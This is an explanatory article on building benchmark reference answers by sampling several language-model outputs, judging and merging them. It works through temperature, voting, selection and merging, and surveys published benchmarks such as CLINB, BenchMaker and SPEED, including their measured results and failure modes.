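# Building benchmark reference answers by sampling, judging and merging model outputs

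## What is a reference answer, and why build one from several model answers?

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions that researchers use to measure and compare AI models. Many benchmarks for language models, which generate text, store a reference answer for each question, also called a gold answer or gold label. The model being tested does not see this answer. A scoring procedure compares the model's answer with the reference answer, counts a match as correct, and reports the share of matches as the score.

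Language models now write whole benchmarks, including the reference answers. In one method, a model answers the same question several times, at a setting that varies its output, and each attempt is a candidate. A model acting as judge criticises the candidates. A model then writes a new answer that combines their strengths, and the builder stores this as the reference. The builder uses this judge only while making the benchmark. The model that later compares test-takers' answers with the reference is the grader, although many papers use "judge" for both.

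### What the reference answer does in scoring

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collects difficult questions from academic experts. Its items have the usual parts: a question, an answer, a rationale explaining the answer, a subject label and the contributor's name. Only the question goes to the model. The answer is used for scoring, and the rationale helps people check the answer later.

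The difficulty of scoring a response depends on how many answers are correct. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) define the problem as deciding whether a response R to a question Q belongs to A_Q, the set of all correct answers to Q. If the set has one member, a program can check whether the two strings are identical, which is called exact match. The older reading-comprehension benchmark SQuAD works this way. In mathematics, a correct answer has infinitely many equivalent forms, but rules can usually establish that two forms, such as 1/2 and 0.5, are equal.

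Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem by listing the correct answer among wrong ones, so scoring only requires comparing letters. About 24% of the items in Humanity's Last Exam are multiple choice. But a model can sometimes pick the right option without being able to produce it. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model on the answer options alone, without the questions, and it still chose correctly 83% of the time on the second version of TruthfulQA, where guessing would give 50%.

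The remaining method is to let the model answer freely and have a grader compare the text with the reference. Phan and colleagues do this for their short-answer questions and instruct the grader to "focus only on whether the answers match". Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, uses an "Equality Checker LLM" to score the 1,000 open answers of HLE-Diamond, a newer version of Phan and colleagues' exam, according to its methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

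A grader depends heavily on the reference. Chandak and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B answer hard problems from MATH, a collection whose answers a rule-based program can verify, and had DeepSeek-V3 grade the results. When DeepSeek-V3 was given the reference, its agreement with the program was 0.98 on Scott's π, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Without the reference, agreement fell to 0.72. The experiment used existing references and tested only grading. This dependence also means that if the reference is wrong, a grader that follows its instructions will mark correct answers as mistakes.

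Such references are hard to write for free-text questions, because nobody can list every acceptable wording and the question does not show how much detail is enough. A good answer to "Why does bread dough rise?" would mention that yeast ferments sugars and gives off carbon dioxide, and that gluten, the elastic protein network in the dough, traps the gas. If the reference mentions only the yeast, a grader may pass an answer that leaves out the gluten, or reject one that focuses on it. If the reference also covers kneading and the steam in the oven, a grader may reject adequate answers that leave those out.

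Phan and colleagues dealt with this by banning open-ended questions. Chandak and colleagues ran into it when they converted two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, to free-text answers. Many questions were too vague without their options or had several right answers, and removing these cut the data by more than half. A reference answer can also be faulty without being false. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) rechecked Humanity's Last Exam in *HLE-Verified* and classified faulty answers as incorrect, incomplete, ambiguous or wrongly formatted.

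### Where reference answers usually come from

Human experts are the obvious alternative to models for writing reference answers, but they are expensive and their answer keys also contain errors. Phan and colleagues offered a $500,000 prize pool for questions and still put expert disagreement at 15.4%. When Zhai and colleagues reviewed the 2,500 items, 668 passed unchanged, 1,143 needed a repair to the question, rationale or answer, and 689 remained uncertain. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported in May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath's problems, which typically take a specialist hours each. The corrected June release, described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

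Taking reference answers from a source document is cheaper. A model writes questions whose answers are in the document, but those answers are no better than the document and the model's reading of it. Code can compute an answer, or check a program by running it, but only if someone can state the question as a computation, and the code may have bugs.

The cheapest source of a reference answer is a single call to a strong model. *LLM-Blender* (Jiang, Ren and Lin, 2023) took 110,000 instructions with "ground truth" outputs from existing collections. ChatGPT or GPT-4 had written about 93% of those outputs, and people had written the rest. A single call yields a fluent answer but no second answer to compare it with.

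### Why sample several candidates

A single sample may be wrong by chance. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on questions that people find easy, arranged in families of four related prompts. The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on single tries, but averaged 85.8% when every answer in a family had to be right. Independent errors would account for much of that drop, since four tries at 97% each all succeed about 89% of the time. Most of the failures involved images, so the figures do not apply directly to text questions. They do show how a very good model, called once for each of several hundred questions, leaves some avoidable mistakes in the answer key.

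A sample may also be correct but incomplete. If one answer about bread explains the yeast and another explains the gluten, a reference containing both is better than either. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) give a real example in *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, in which six models answered a prompt about the song "Smooth". One reply identified it as a collaboration between Rob Thomas and Santana, another mentioned its 12 weeks at the top of the Billboard Hot 100, and a third described its mix of rock, pop and Latin music. The merged answer included all of this, but the GPT-4-based evaluator gave it a preference score of 0.99, the same as the best single reply. These replies came from six different models, and six samples from one model may well overlap more.

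Several candidates can be turned into one answer by voting, selection or merging. Voting takes the answer that most candidates give. It requires a program to recognise when answers are the same, so it works for answers like "42" but not for the bread question. Selection keeps one candidate unchanged. It works on any text, but the result can never be better than the best candidate. Merging, which papers also call synthesis, fusion or aggregation, means writing a new answer from the content of several candidates. The merged answer can be better than any of them, but it can also repeat a false claim from one candidate or contain one that appeared in none.

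The main worry about this approach is that the reference answers come from the same kind of system they are used to test. Suppose the models have all absorbed a popular myth from their training text. Every candidate repeats the myth, the judge finds no disagreement, and the merged reference states it with confidence. Scoring against that reference then rewards the myth and penalises the correct answer. Because of such shared errors, agreement among candidates is weaker evidence of truth than agreement among independent sources. A judge may also favour text like its own. *DPDisc* (Zhang, Mihindukulasooriya and colleagues, 2025), which used five models to write its benchmark requests because manual annotation was too expensive, lists this "self-enhancement bias" among the known limits of using models as evaluators.

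A builder can partly answer this objection. The reference answer can draw on many attempts, several models and a round of criticism, while the model under test may get one attempt, so the reference answer could be better than the answers it is used to score, even if the same model produced both. This process can correct mistakes that vary between attempts, but not a mistake that appears in every attempt.

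### Temperature

The setting that makes the attempts differ is the temperature. Before each token, a language model assigns a score z to every token it could write next. The softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

In this formula, p_i is the probability of token i, T is the temperature, and the sum runs over all tokens. Suppose three tokens have scores 2, 1 and 0. At T = 0.5, dividing the scores by T gives 4, 2 and 0, whose exponentials are 54.6, 7.39 and 1. These add up to 62.99, so the leading token has probability 54.6 / 62.99, or 0.867. At T = 1.5, its probability is only 0.563.

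| Token | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.867 | 0.665 | 0.563 |
| B | 1 | 0.117 | 0.245 | 0.289 |
| C | 0 | 0.016 | 0.090 | 0.148 |

A low temperature sharpens the distribution and a high one flattens it, without changing the order of the tokens. Across five samples, token C has about an 8% chance of appearing at least once at this position at T = 0.5, and about a 55% chance at T = 1.5. Each token also changes the scores for the tokens after it, so one early difference can lead to two very different answers. The formula doesn't account for whether a token leads to a true statement, so a higher temperature makes unlikely mistakes more frequent as well as unlikely insights.

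### History: three methods for better answers

The procedure grew out of methods for improving a model's replies. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced a form of voting called self-consistency. The model writes out its reasoning and a final answer 40 times, at a temperature between 0.5 and 0.7 depending on the model. A program then ignores the reasoning and selects the most common final answer. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4%. The much weaker UL2-20B improved only from 4.1% to 7.3%. Weighting each vote by the probability the model assigned to that solution, adjusted for length, did no better than a plain count, because the model assigned similar probabilities to right and wrong solutions.

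*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still treats self-consistency as standard material and explains why it works. Even if only 30% of samples are correct, the vote picks the right answer as long as the wrong answers are scattered over many values. But if 45% of samples give the same wrong answer, drawing more samples only makes that answer more likely to win.

Voting needs a fixed set of possible answers, but the next two methods don't. In LLM-Blender, published by Jiang and colleagues in 2023, eleven open models answer an instruction, a trained ranker compares all 55 pairs of answers, and a second trained model writes a new answer from the top three. It uses many models because even Vicuna, which gave the best reply most often, did so for only 21% of instructions. When ChatGPT ranked the results of 12 methods, LLM-Blender's average rank was 3.2, compared with 3.9 for the best single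 model.

Mixture-of-Agents (2024) replaced the trained components with a prompt. The prompt instructs a model to combine other models' replies into one answer and includes a warning that some of them may be biased or incorrect. This step can be repeated over several rounds. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a GPT-4-based evaluator compares replies to 805 instructions, the system scored 65.1% using only open models, against 57.5% for GPT-4o. A smaller comparison in the same paper is more relevant to reference answers. In a two-layer version with Qwen1.5-110B-Chat as the merging model, the score was 47.8% with one candidate, 56.7% with six candidates from a single model at temperature 0.7, and 61.3% with six candidates from different models. Merging also scored higher than having the merging model pick one candidate. Selection is still used, however. *Scoring, Reasoning, and Selecting the Best!* (Chen,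 Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which several models score every candidate and the highest-scoring one is used unchanged.

Nobody designed these methods to produce answer keys. Researchers could test self-consistency by counting correct answers because GSM8K already had references. The evaluations of LLM-Blender and Mixture-of-Agents relied largely on another model's comparisons of replies, and a reply can win a comparison even if it contains a false sentence. In a reference answer, that sentence would affect the score of every model that takes the test.

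## How are the candidates sampled, judged and merged, and which benchmarks do this?

The procedure for building reference answers takes its sampling and merging steps from methods such as Mixture-of-Agents, and adds a way to check the result and discard it. Unlike a chatbot, which has to give its user some answer, a benchmark builder can drop any question whose answer stays in doubt.

### The procedure step by step

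The builder starts with a question, a model to answer it, a judge, and a model to write the merged answer. One model can fill all three roles. A source of truth outside the models, such as a document or a program, helps a great deal if one exists. The main settings are the number of candidates, N, and the temperature, T. The output is either a reference answer or a decision to discard the question.

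1. Draw N candidates. Send the question to the answering model N times at temperature T, each time in a new conversation, so that no attempt can copy an earlier one.
2. Hide the candidates' origin and shuffle them. Delete model names and anything else that identifies the writer, then put the candidates in random order.
3. Judge the candidates. Give the judge the question and all the candidates. Ask for the strengths and errors of each one, and for every point on which two candidates contradict each other.
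4. Merge. Give the merging model the question, the candidates and the judge's notes. Ask for one answer that keeps the correct content, leaves out the errors and takes a side on each contradiction.
5. Check the merged answer. Look for claims that appear in no candidate, for a final answer that doesn't follow from its own explanation, and for any conflict with the outside source of truth.
6. Store or discard. Store an answer that passes, along with its candidates and the judge's notes, so that people can later trace a mistake to the step that caused it. If the answer fails, repeat step 4 with a note of the fault, or discard the question.

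This takes N + 3 model calls per question, or 11 for eight candidates. Judging in pairs takes more calls because eight candidates make 28 pairs, which means 56 comparisons if the judge compares each pair in both orders.

When the choice between candidates is close, it is worth judging them in both orders, because a judge may favour whichever comes first. Shuffling the order stops this bias from helping the same model every time, but one candidate still comes first on each question. The grader in *CLINB* (Huebscher, Mach and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of questions about climate change, addresses the same problem by comparing two answers in both orders, repeating this three times, and declaring a tie unless one answer wins the majority.

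The other settings vary widely in published work. Self-consistency used 40 candidates and Mixture-of-Agents used six, at temperatures of 0.7 or lower. Among benchmark builders, *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (Yuan, Feng and colleagues, 2025) sampled at a temperature of 1. *A Judge-free LLM Open-ended Generation Benchmark Based on the Distributional Hypothesis* (Imajo, Hirano and colleagues, 2025) used the same temperature and drew three million candidates for every question. A temperature of 1 is high only compared with everyday settings, because the softmax formula then leaves the model's own probabilities unchanged and does not flatten them. Imajo and colleagues also trimmed the probabilities by limiting each choice to the 1,000 most probable tokens and cutting off the least likely 2% of the probability.

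### What the prompts ask for

The answering prompt determines the candidates' form. Imajo and colleagues wanted short answers in the style of official Japanese documents, so they put 20 sample questions and answers before each real question and asked for one line in the same style and length. Candidates of similar length and layout are easier to compare. The examples also make the candidates more alike, which counteracts the variety added by the high temperature.

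Yuan and colleagues published a good example of a judging prompt. It gives the judge a question and two candidate solutions, and the judge first decides whether the question itself is correct and clear. The judge then works through both solutions step by step, rates the question at 0, 0.5 or 1, and names the correct option. The prompt includes a warning against preferring a candidate because it is long. If no option is correct, or if more than one is, the judge answers "None". This rule matters because a judge that must always name a winner will name one even for a broken question, and the benchmark's builder won't find out that the question is broken.

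Yuan and colleagues had the model Qwen-Plus rate items from MATH. They treated every item as correct, so difficulty should not have affected the ratings, but harder items received lower ones. The judge also wrote longer analyses for harder items, and once the researchers controlled for length, difficulty no longer had a significant effect. They suggest that a longer analysis gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. Discarding every candidate below a fixed rating may therefore remove correct answers to hard questions.

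Papers describe the merging prompt in full less often than any other part of the procedure. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) prints its prompt. Thomson is a family of models that the information company Thomson Reuters trained from open Qwen models. The paper covers training rather than a benchmark, but a benchmark builder would need the same merging step. The prompt contains the whole conversation, the shuffled candidates and an instruction to write "a better generation that combines the strength of each of them". The result should respond to the task, sound natural to a native speaker, and convey the most relevant and accurate information in a responsible way.

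Two further instructions address faults in the merged answers. Some answers contained phrases such as "combining the best of both responses", so the prompt now has the model answer as if it were doing the task itself, without mentioning the earlier texts. In an answer key, a phrase like "as mentioned in Generation 1" would refer to a text the grader never sees. The model also copied the candidates' formatting, so the prompt now limits it to the format rules in the original task.

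The merging prompt comes in two versions. In one, the model sees each candidate's reasoning and answer under separate labels, so that it treats the reasoning as evidence and doesn't imitate the layout. In the other, which Chen and colleagues use for legal reasoning, the model sees only the answers. Showing the reasoning can help to settle a contradiction, because the decisive fact may appear only there. But it also makes the input much longer, and a page of confident reasoning may make a wrong answer look better than a right answer given without any.

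Thomson's prompt produces the merged answer in one call, with no separate judging step or written comparison of the candidates. Its only guidance on contradictions is the general request for accuracy. Huebscher and colleagues prompt the model to combine all the key points and to settle conflicts by consulting the evidence that each answer cites. If the evidence doesn't settle a conflict, the merged answer should include the different views and explain them. The model then removes any references and images that the new answer no longer needs.

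If a reference answer includes two conflicting views, a grader could accept either as a match, so a merge that would be sensible in an answer for a person to read is a problem here. A builder should treat an unresolved conflict as a reason to discard the question, unless the disagreement is itself the correct answer, as it would be for a question that scientists still dispute.

### A worked example

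Suppose a benchmark builder wants a reference answer to the question "How many years from 1896 to 1912 inclusive were leap years?" The correct answer is 4. A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that a year divisible by 100 must also be divisible by 400. The year 1900 is not divisible by 400, so the leap years are 1896, 1904, 1908 and 1912.

The builder draws four candidates:

- Candidate A answers 5, and lists 1896, 1900, 1904, 1908 and 1912.
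- Candidate B answers 5, because (1912 − 1896) / 4 + 1 = 5.
- Candidate C answers 5, with no working.
- Candidate D answers 4, because 1900 was not a leap year.

| Method | What happens | Stored answer |
|---|---|---|
| Voting | A program counts three answers of 5 and one of 4 | 5 (wrong) |
| Selection | The judge tests 1900 against the calendar rule and picks D | 4 (right) |
| Selection | The judge takes agreement as a sign of truth and picks A | 5 (wrong) |
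| Merging | The model takes the list from A and removes 1900 because of D | 4, with the four years and the rule (right) |
| Merging | The model takes the total from A, B and C and the exception from D | 5, with a list of four years (wrong) |

Voting cannot succeed here, whatever the judge knows, because the program doesn't use the candidates' reasons. Selection and merging both succeed if the judge notices that the candidates disagree about 1900 and then applies the rule correctly. This is why step 3 includes finding contradictions as well as listing errors. The disagreement about 1900 is easy to notice, and it narrows a vague request to find mistakes to one small question with a definite answer.

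The successful merged answer is slightly better than candidate D because it names the four years. The addition hardly matters here, since the grader only needs the number. Added detail would matter for the bread dough question, where it is part of a complete answer.

Merging can also fail in ways that selection can't. The last row of the table shows a reference with a correct explanation but the wrong total, which the merging model produced from two internally consistent candidates. A grader that compares only final answers would then mark 4 as wrong, even though the reference lists exactly four years. The merging model could also write "four or five, depending on whether one counts 1900", which a lenient grader could match with both answers. Step 5 should catch the first fault, since anyone can count the listed years, and reject the second because the question has only one answer. A few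 lines of code that apply the calendar rule would give the correct answer without any judge.

The effect of drawing more candidates depends on the method. Suppose the model answers 4 a quarter of the time and 5 otherwise, and that the attempts are independent.

| Candidates | Chance that at least one answers 4 | Chance that most answer 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 3 | 58% | 16% |
| 5 | 76% | 10% |
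| 9 | 92% | 5% |

With nine candidates, at least one is almost always correct, but a vote is nearly certain to pick a wrong answer. The extra candidates help only if the judge can identify the correct one. If the judge incorrectly treats 1900 as a leap year, it will mark down candidate D for an error that isn't there.

### Benchmarks that merge

Published benchmarks use parts of this procedure, but none of the five described here performs all four steps of sampling candidates at a high temperature, criticising them, merging them and storing the merged text as the reference answer.

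CLINB comes closest to this method. Its questions come from real users of ChatClimate, a chatbot about climate change. For each question, Huebscher and colleagues collected at least three answers that people, mostly doctoral students and postdocs in the field, had prepared with help from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model drafted an outline, the person corrected it, the model turned it into prose, and the person corrected that too. The model then wrote another candidate alone, using web search, and produced one more by merging the existing answers.

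Human judges compared answers two at a time, never including one of their own, and marked the ways each answer was better. This produced 8,654 preferences, or about two for each pair of answers. The researchers ranked the answers to each question with PageRank, Google's original algorithm for ranking web pages. An answer prepared by a person and a model came first for 70.3% of the questions, the answer by the model alone for 19.1%, and the merged answer for 10.5%.

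These figures make the merged answers look worse than they were, because each one was ranked against several human-assisted answers. The benchmark has roughly 180 questions and 1,330 candidates, or about seven per question. If every candidate had an equal chance, the merged answer would come first about 14% of the time. It did a little worse than that, and the model's independent answer did a little better. The rankings are also noisy because each pair got only two opinions, and for most questions the preferences were circular, with A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A. The result gives no sign that merging produced the best available answer, but it doesn't show that it did much harm.

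Huebscher and colleagues merged the candidates for each question into a rubric instead of storing any of them as a reference. Gemini 2.5 Pro read all the answers to a question, along with people's preferences among them, and drafted a rubric describing what a good answer should contain and which mistakes to look for. Climate scientists then edited each rubric by hand. They found the drafts impressive but sometimes shallow. One draft, for a question about limiting warming to a given level, left out scenarios in which the temperature overshoots the limit and comes back down. Others relied on a question's premise without addressing whether it made sense.

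A marking guide has an advantage over a reference answer when the tested models are stronger than the model that helped to write the candidates. CLINB's grader rated GPT-5's answers at 1150 and the best human-assisted answers at 945 on an Elo scale, the system used to rank chess players. The doctoral students and postdocs reversed that order, rating GPT-5's answers at 906 and the human-assisted ones at 1015. The senior scientists sided with the grader on a sample of 72 disputed comparisons, although such a small sample leaves wide margins of error. If the senior scientists were right, a reference taken from the best candidate would have been worse than some of the answers it was meant to score.

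### A benchmark that votes

Yuan and colleagues use voting to check an existing answer. In their system, BenchMaker, GPT-4o mini writes a multiple-choice question, a rationale, the options and a label that marks the correct option. The label is the reference answer. The model checks each part as it writes and starts again if it finds a mistake.

The model then answers the finished question T times, and a program takes the majority answer. If this matches the label, the label stays the same. Otherwise, the model uses the judging prompt described above to compare the rationales behind the label and the majority answer, and decides on the final label.

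On the leap-year question, this method would keep a correct label of 4 even if the majority answered 5, provided the comparison picks the right answer. But if the label were 5, it would match the majority, so no comparison would take place and the wrong answer would go into the benchmark. Comparing answers only when the label and the majority disagree saves work, but it misses errors they share.

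Yuan and colleagues tested the two safeguards on generated mathematics questions, adding them one at a time. Qwen-Plus rated how well-formed and correct the items were, and the scores were adjusted for the length of its analyses and scaled so that the human-written MATH collection scores 1. The score was 0.623 without the safeguards. Checking each part during writing raised it to 0.924, and adding the vote with its comparison raised it to 1.019 and increased the cost from $0.003 to $0.004 per item. Because the score is a model's rating relative to MATH, it can exceed 1 and is not a percentage of correct answers. A manual check of 80 items from the finished system still found mistakes.

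The timing of the criticism made a difference. In another variant, the model judged each item as a whole and then repaired it, which is closer to a usual critique. This brought small improvements in mathematics and little benefit on MMLU-Pro-style questions.

The repeated answers turned out to have a second use, as a measure of difficulty. BenchMaker gives each question the difficulty score

β = (number of answers that differ from the label) / T

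For MMLU-Pro-style questions, β had a rank correlation of 0.415 with difficulty, measured by the error rates of 12 other models. The model's own ratings of how hard its questions were had a correlation of 0.089. Candidates disagree about hard questions as well as broken ones, so a builder who drops every disputed question will end up with an easier benchmark.

Seeking out disagreement carries the opposite risk. BenchMaker uses its most disputed questions as examples when it writes harder ones. When Yuan and colleagues added this step and another that encourages difficulty, the quality score for mathematics fell from 1.019 to 0.930. Harder questions are more likely to be answered incorrectly, which may explain some of the drop. Some of the disputed questions may also have had wrong labels, which would make them look difficult and get them chosen as examples.

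### Benchmarks that filter or select

The benchmark by Imajo and colleagues uses the most samples of the five. It contains 50 questions from the Japanese school curriculum, such as "What is renewable energy?" Three Japanese models each generated a million responses per question, which makes 150 million in total, although the paper gives 1.5 billion. For three questions that the models could not answer, the researchers added sentences from web pages to the prompt.

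A series of filters then reduced the responses to 1,000 per question. First, the researchers read responses and wrote rules to remove those with known mistakes. For example, one question asks how often the hands of a clock overlap in a day, which is 22 times, so a rule removed any response containing 11 or 23. Next, a program removed every response containing a sequence of five characters that appeared in no other response to that question. This catches one-off errors, such as a slightly wrong map coordinate. The program then kept the 30,000 responses closest to 100 characters long and chose 1,000 whose mix of character sequences best matched the mix in the larger group.

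The frequency filter works like a vote on small pieces of text, so it too fails when responses share an error. If thousands of responses contain the same false statement, every piece of that statement is common and passes the filter. Imajo and colleagues needed the handwritten rules for cases where a model had learned something wrong and repeated it. Writing rules for each question is manageable with 50 questions, but with 5,000 it would be close to writing the answers by hand.

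The benchmark stores all 1,000 responses and uses no grader. A program scores a new answer partly by how closely its character sequences match those in the reference set, and partly by whether it contains key terms that the researchers chose. For a question about superconductivity, the terms include "temperature", "resistance" and "magnetic". The reference set itself scored only 0.505 on key terms, while the researchers' own sample answers scored 1.000. Filtering for common content had produced typical answers, which left out about half of what the researchers considered essential. Merging is meant to address this weakness.

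The scores were still useful. Across 50 models, they had a correlation of 0.99 with ratings by GPT-4o, which graded the same questions using the human-written samples as references. Using responses from just one of the three models as references, instead of the combined set, gave nearly identical results (correlation above 0.999). The scores are therefore stable, but the three models could still share mistakes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o both scored higher than the reference set, so the references could still be used to measure models stronger than the ones that wrote them.

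*RAVEL* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses human texts as references unless a model's text is judged better. Its benchmark, C3EBench, contains 1,258 writing tasks in Chinese and English. The researchers collected professional texts such as stories, reports and contracts, and derived from each one an instruction that could have produced it. They gave the instructions to GPT-4o, GLM-4.5-plus and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and compared the outputs with the human texts in blind pairwise comparisons. A model's text won in 10.5% of cases and became the reference.

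This method selects from four candidates, and hiding their origin makes the comparison fairer. Some of the replacements may still be accidents, because each human text was compared with three model texts. If the human text were always better but each comparison wrongly favoured the model 3.6% of the time, a model would still win at least once in 10.5% of cases. Judgments of writing quality can easily be that unreliable. Repeating the comparisons that a model won would have removed most accidental wins with little extra work, because only about a tenth of the items were involved. The comparisons also judged overall quality, which may be all that matters for a story, but a better-written answer to a factual question could still be less accurate.

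### A benchmark that revises one answer

*Integrated Framework for LLM Evaluation with Answer Generation* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the critique step with models in every role. Its system, SPEED, gets varied answers by prompting one model in three ways: with a plain prompt, in the role of an expert, and with instructions to break the problem into stages. The same model then chooses the answer it judges most reliable. Two critic models, both built on Llama-3.1-8B, comment on the chosen answer, one looking for false statements and the other for offensive language. The first model uses their comments to revise the answer, which becomes the reference.

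The method selects one answer and revises it, without using the two rejected answers again. If a rejected answer contained a correct point that the chosen answer lacked, the revision can recover that point only if a critic happens to raise it.

To measure the effect of the criticism, Lee and colleagues ran the system on three existing datasets and had GPT-4o compare the answers from before and after revision with the known correct ones. MMLU contains exam questions from many subjects, while MRQA, like SQuAD, tests reading comprehension. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

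| Answering model | MMLU | MRQA | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-1B | 9.80 → 11.20 | 39.40 → 51.10 | 43.85 → 59.83 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.97 → 25.31 | 73.10 → 73.49 | 80.59 → 83.33 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 5.57 → 10.45 | 20.16 → 44.60 | 20.16 → 44.96 |
| Orca2-13B | 23.19 → 23.95 | 81.70 → 81.92 | 91.96 → 93.61 |

Criticism helped in 11 of the 12 cases, and it helped most when a weak model was answering questions about a passage, where the critic could check statements against the text. On MMLU, where the critic has only its own knowledge, the gains were small and Qwen2.5-7B became worse. Lee and colleagues suggest that this model was already accurate and had little room to improve. That is hard to accept for a score of 30%, especially as Orca2-13B improved from 92% on SQuAD. Possibly, the critic objected to correct answers and the model abandoned them.

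Final accuracy matters more to a benchmark builder, and on MMLU the best of the four models ended with about 25% of its answers correct. The format may explain part of the low score, since the models had to answer in free text and some exam questions make little sense without their options. All four models are also small and far behind current ones. Still, the experiment shows that a full cycle of sampling, choosing, criticising and revising can leave an answer key mostly wrong if the models don't know the subject.

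Of the five benchmarks, only CLINB writes a merged answer from several candidates, and it uses that answer as material for a rubric.

| Benchmark | Source of variety | Judging | What the builder stores |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLINB, by Huebscher and colleagues | Several people working with a model, one model answer, one merged answer | People compare pairs and mark the strengths of each answer | A rubric that a model drafts and scientists edit |
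| BenchMaker, by Yuan and colleagues | Repeated answers from one model at temperature 1 | A model compares two rationales if the vote conflicts with the label | One label |
| Judge-free benchmark, by Imajo and colleagues | A million responses from each of three models at temperature 1 | Handwritten rules and a frequency filter | 1,000 responses per question |
| C3EBench, by Feng and colleagues | One human text and the outputs of three models | Blind comparison in pairs | The human text, or a model's text in 10.5% of cases |
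| SPEED, by Lee and colleagues | Three styles of prompt | The model picks one answer and two critics comment on it | One revised answer |

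## Does a high temperature produce candidates that differ where it matters?

Two candidates can differ in their wording, in the details they include, or in whether the answer is right. Candidates for the leap-year question might present their count as a list, a formula or a bare number, and all of them might wrongly count 1900 as a leap year. A judge that compares them will find no contradiction, so comparison helps it find a mistake only when the candidates differ in correctness.

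Temperature doesn't control whether samples differ in wording or in correctness, and at many positions the alternative tokens are just synonyms. If one sample answers a given question correctly with probability p, two independent samples differ in correctness with probability 2p(1 − p). This is 50% when p is 0.5, 18% when p is 0.9, and zero when the model makes the same mistake every time.

### What voting can gain

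Voting is the easiest method to analyse. Suppose a question has one right answer and one tempting wrong answer. With five independent samples, the vote is right if at least three of them are:

P(vote is right) = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

| Chance that one sample is right | Chance that a vote of five is right | Chance that at least one of five is right |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | over 99.9% |
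| 70% | 84% | 99.8% |
| 50% | 50% | 97% |
| 40% | 32% | 92% |
| 20% | 6% | 67% |

A vote of five therefore raises 70% accuracy to 84% but lowers 40% accuracy to 32%. The last column shows the highest accuracy that selection could reach with a perfect judge.

A model's average accuracy doesn't show which row applies, because p varies from question to question. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on the easy 80% of questions and 20% of the time on the hard 20%. One sample scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 76%. With unlimited samples, the vote is right on every easy question and wrong on every hard one, so it scores 80%. Voting over five samples already scores about 80%. A perfect selector with the same five samples would score 93%, because the right answer appears at least once for two thirds of the hard questions.

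Correlation describes the same limit in another way. If every pair of samples has error correlation r, the average of n samples is as noisy as the average of a smaller number of independent ones:

effective samples = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Eight samples at r = 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.8 independent samples, and even a thousand are equivalent to slightly less than 2, because the formula's result can't exceed 1/r. Samples from one model are correlated in this sense even if the model generates each answer independently, because the same questions are hard every time. In the example above, the variance of p across questions is 0.0784 and the variance of a single right-or-wrong result is 0.1824, so r is 0.0784 / 0.1824, or about 0.43. The formula measures noise in an average, and its result can't be converted directly into the accuracy of a vote.

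### How far repeated sampling goes in practice

In *Best-of-∞*, Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2026) estimated the score that voting approaches as the number of samples grows without limit. They drew at least 80 answers per problem from each of 11 open models, mostly at a temperature of 0.6. The table gives their results for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. AIME is a high-school mathematics contest with 30 problems a year, and GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each.

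| Test | One sample | Vote of five | Unlimited voting | At least one of five right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 74.4% | 85.4% | 90.0% | 91.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 78.0% | 88.1% | 90.0% | 91.3% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 64.2% | 70.1% | 72.2% | 86.0% |
| MATH-500 | 92.8% | 95.3% | 96.0% | 95.6% |

The five-sample figures come from a separate comparison in which a randomly chosen sample scored 67.7% on GPQA-Diamond, so gaps of two or three points between columns mean little. Voting clearly helped on the contest problems, and most of the gain came from the first five samples. The large gap on GPQA-Diamond between voting and a perfect selector is partly due to the multiple-choice format, because five random guesses among four options include the right one 76% of the time.

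The counts for single problems show why voting stops improving. The answer to problem 15 of AIME 2025 is 735. GPT-OSS-20B never gave it in 85 attempts, nor did Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning in 160. Both models most often answered 147. A builder who sampled both would see models from two companies agree on a wrong answer, and extra samples at those settings, however many, would probably not help. On problem 13, GPT-OSS-20B was right in only 17 of 85 attempts, but the vote still picked the right answer because the wrong ones were scattered. On problem 22, Phi-4-reasoning was right in 45 of 160 attempts, but the vote picked 60671, which a simple format check would have rejected because AIME answers never exceed 999.

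In *ThinkFuse*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured the same gap for a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, as a baseline for their system. They report pass@5, the share of questions for which at least one of five samples is right. On AIME 2024, pass@5 was 70.0%, but voting over five samples scored 53.3%, no better than a single answer. On NQ-Open, a set of factual questions from Google searches, pass@5 was 48.5% and voting scored 39.0%, up from 29.5% for a single answer. A perfect judge could therefore have improved on voting in both tests. But for about half of the factual questions, none of the five samples was right, and a judge could have answered those correctly only from its own knowledge.

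On GPQA-Diamond, voting lowered the score from 54.0% to 50.0%. Pass@5 was 71.2%, which is lower than five random guesses would achieve. This suggests that the model often repeated the same wrong option. The voting rule was also unusually strict. If no answer received more than half of the votes, Kang and colleagues used the first sample, so an answer with two votes out of five could lose to an answer with one.

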